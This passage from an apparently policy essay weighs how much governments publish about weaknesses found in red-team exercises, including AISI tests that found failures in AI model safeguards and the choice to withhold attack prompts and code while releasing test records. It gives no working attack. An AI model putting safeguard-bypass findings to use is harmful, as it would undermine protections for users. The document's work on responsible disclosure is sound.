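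A ministry that finds a weakness in a classified exercise may be unable to tell the supplier who could repair it. NNSA solved this problem by separating what the defenders needed from the rest of what it knew. A supplier needs to know which part of its product failed, but usually not which foreign intelligence service the exercise was about. Testers can write a version of the finding with only the details the supplier needs while the exercise is still running, instead of asking for declassification months later.

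### How much to publish

The main argument for publishing a fault is that testers don't know everyone who has it, so telling its owner privately isn't enough. Other developers may have built their filters similarly, and other organisations may run the same software. Publication also pressures an owner who would rather do nothing, and lets outsiders check whether a repair was as good as the owner claims.

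Secrecy also protects less when attackers can run the search themselves. The code in the British trial was already public, so a criminal with £13,000 could have run much the same search. That openness helped the government too, because departments could share the code with AI companies with little additional review.

The case for restricting publication is strongest for attacks on a model's safeguards. OpenAI says AISI found some failures that would have been far harder for an outsider to find, because AISI had inside information and accounts that couldn't be banned. Publishing the method would give attackers the benefit of that access. Retraining a filter may also take longer than patching a program, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

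Attackers may also make faster use of what testers publish. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By then, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks, which suggested that disclosure was doing little harm. Martin reports that experts had still not seen such a rise in early November, although Horne warned that an unprecedented increase in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months. At the end of November, the Prime Minister told MPs of a jump in reported AI-assisted attacks, which makes the earlier calm less reassuring.

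Under an existing compromise in cyber security, the finder of a weakness tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In September 2025 AISI and the NCSC explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. The approach is a good default for governments if they make an exception for weaknesses nobody can repair. In the British code trial, the government similarly described a serious fault after departments had fixed the critical ones.

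Much of the disagreement disappears once an agency separates the method of an attack from the record of the test. The agency can withhold the prompts, working code and network map that attackers want. It can nearly always publish what taxpayers and other defenders need to know: which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were off, how serious the failure was, and whether the repair survived a second test. When the American centre stopped publishing its research, outsiders lost access to both the methods and the test records.

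Organisers should settle before the test who will decide what to publish, and by what date. A ministry embarrassed by a result can easily call it too dangerous to release, and may withhold it for years, as the Pentagon did with Van Riper's report.
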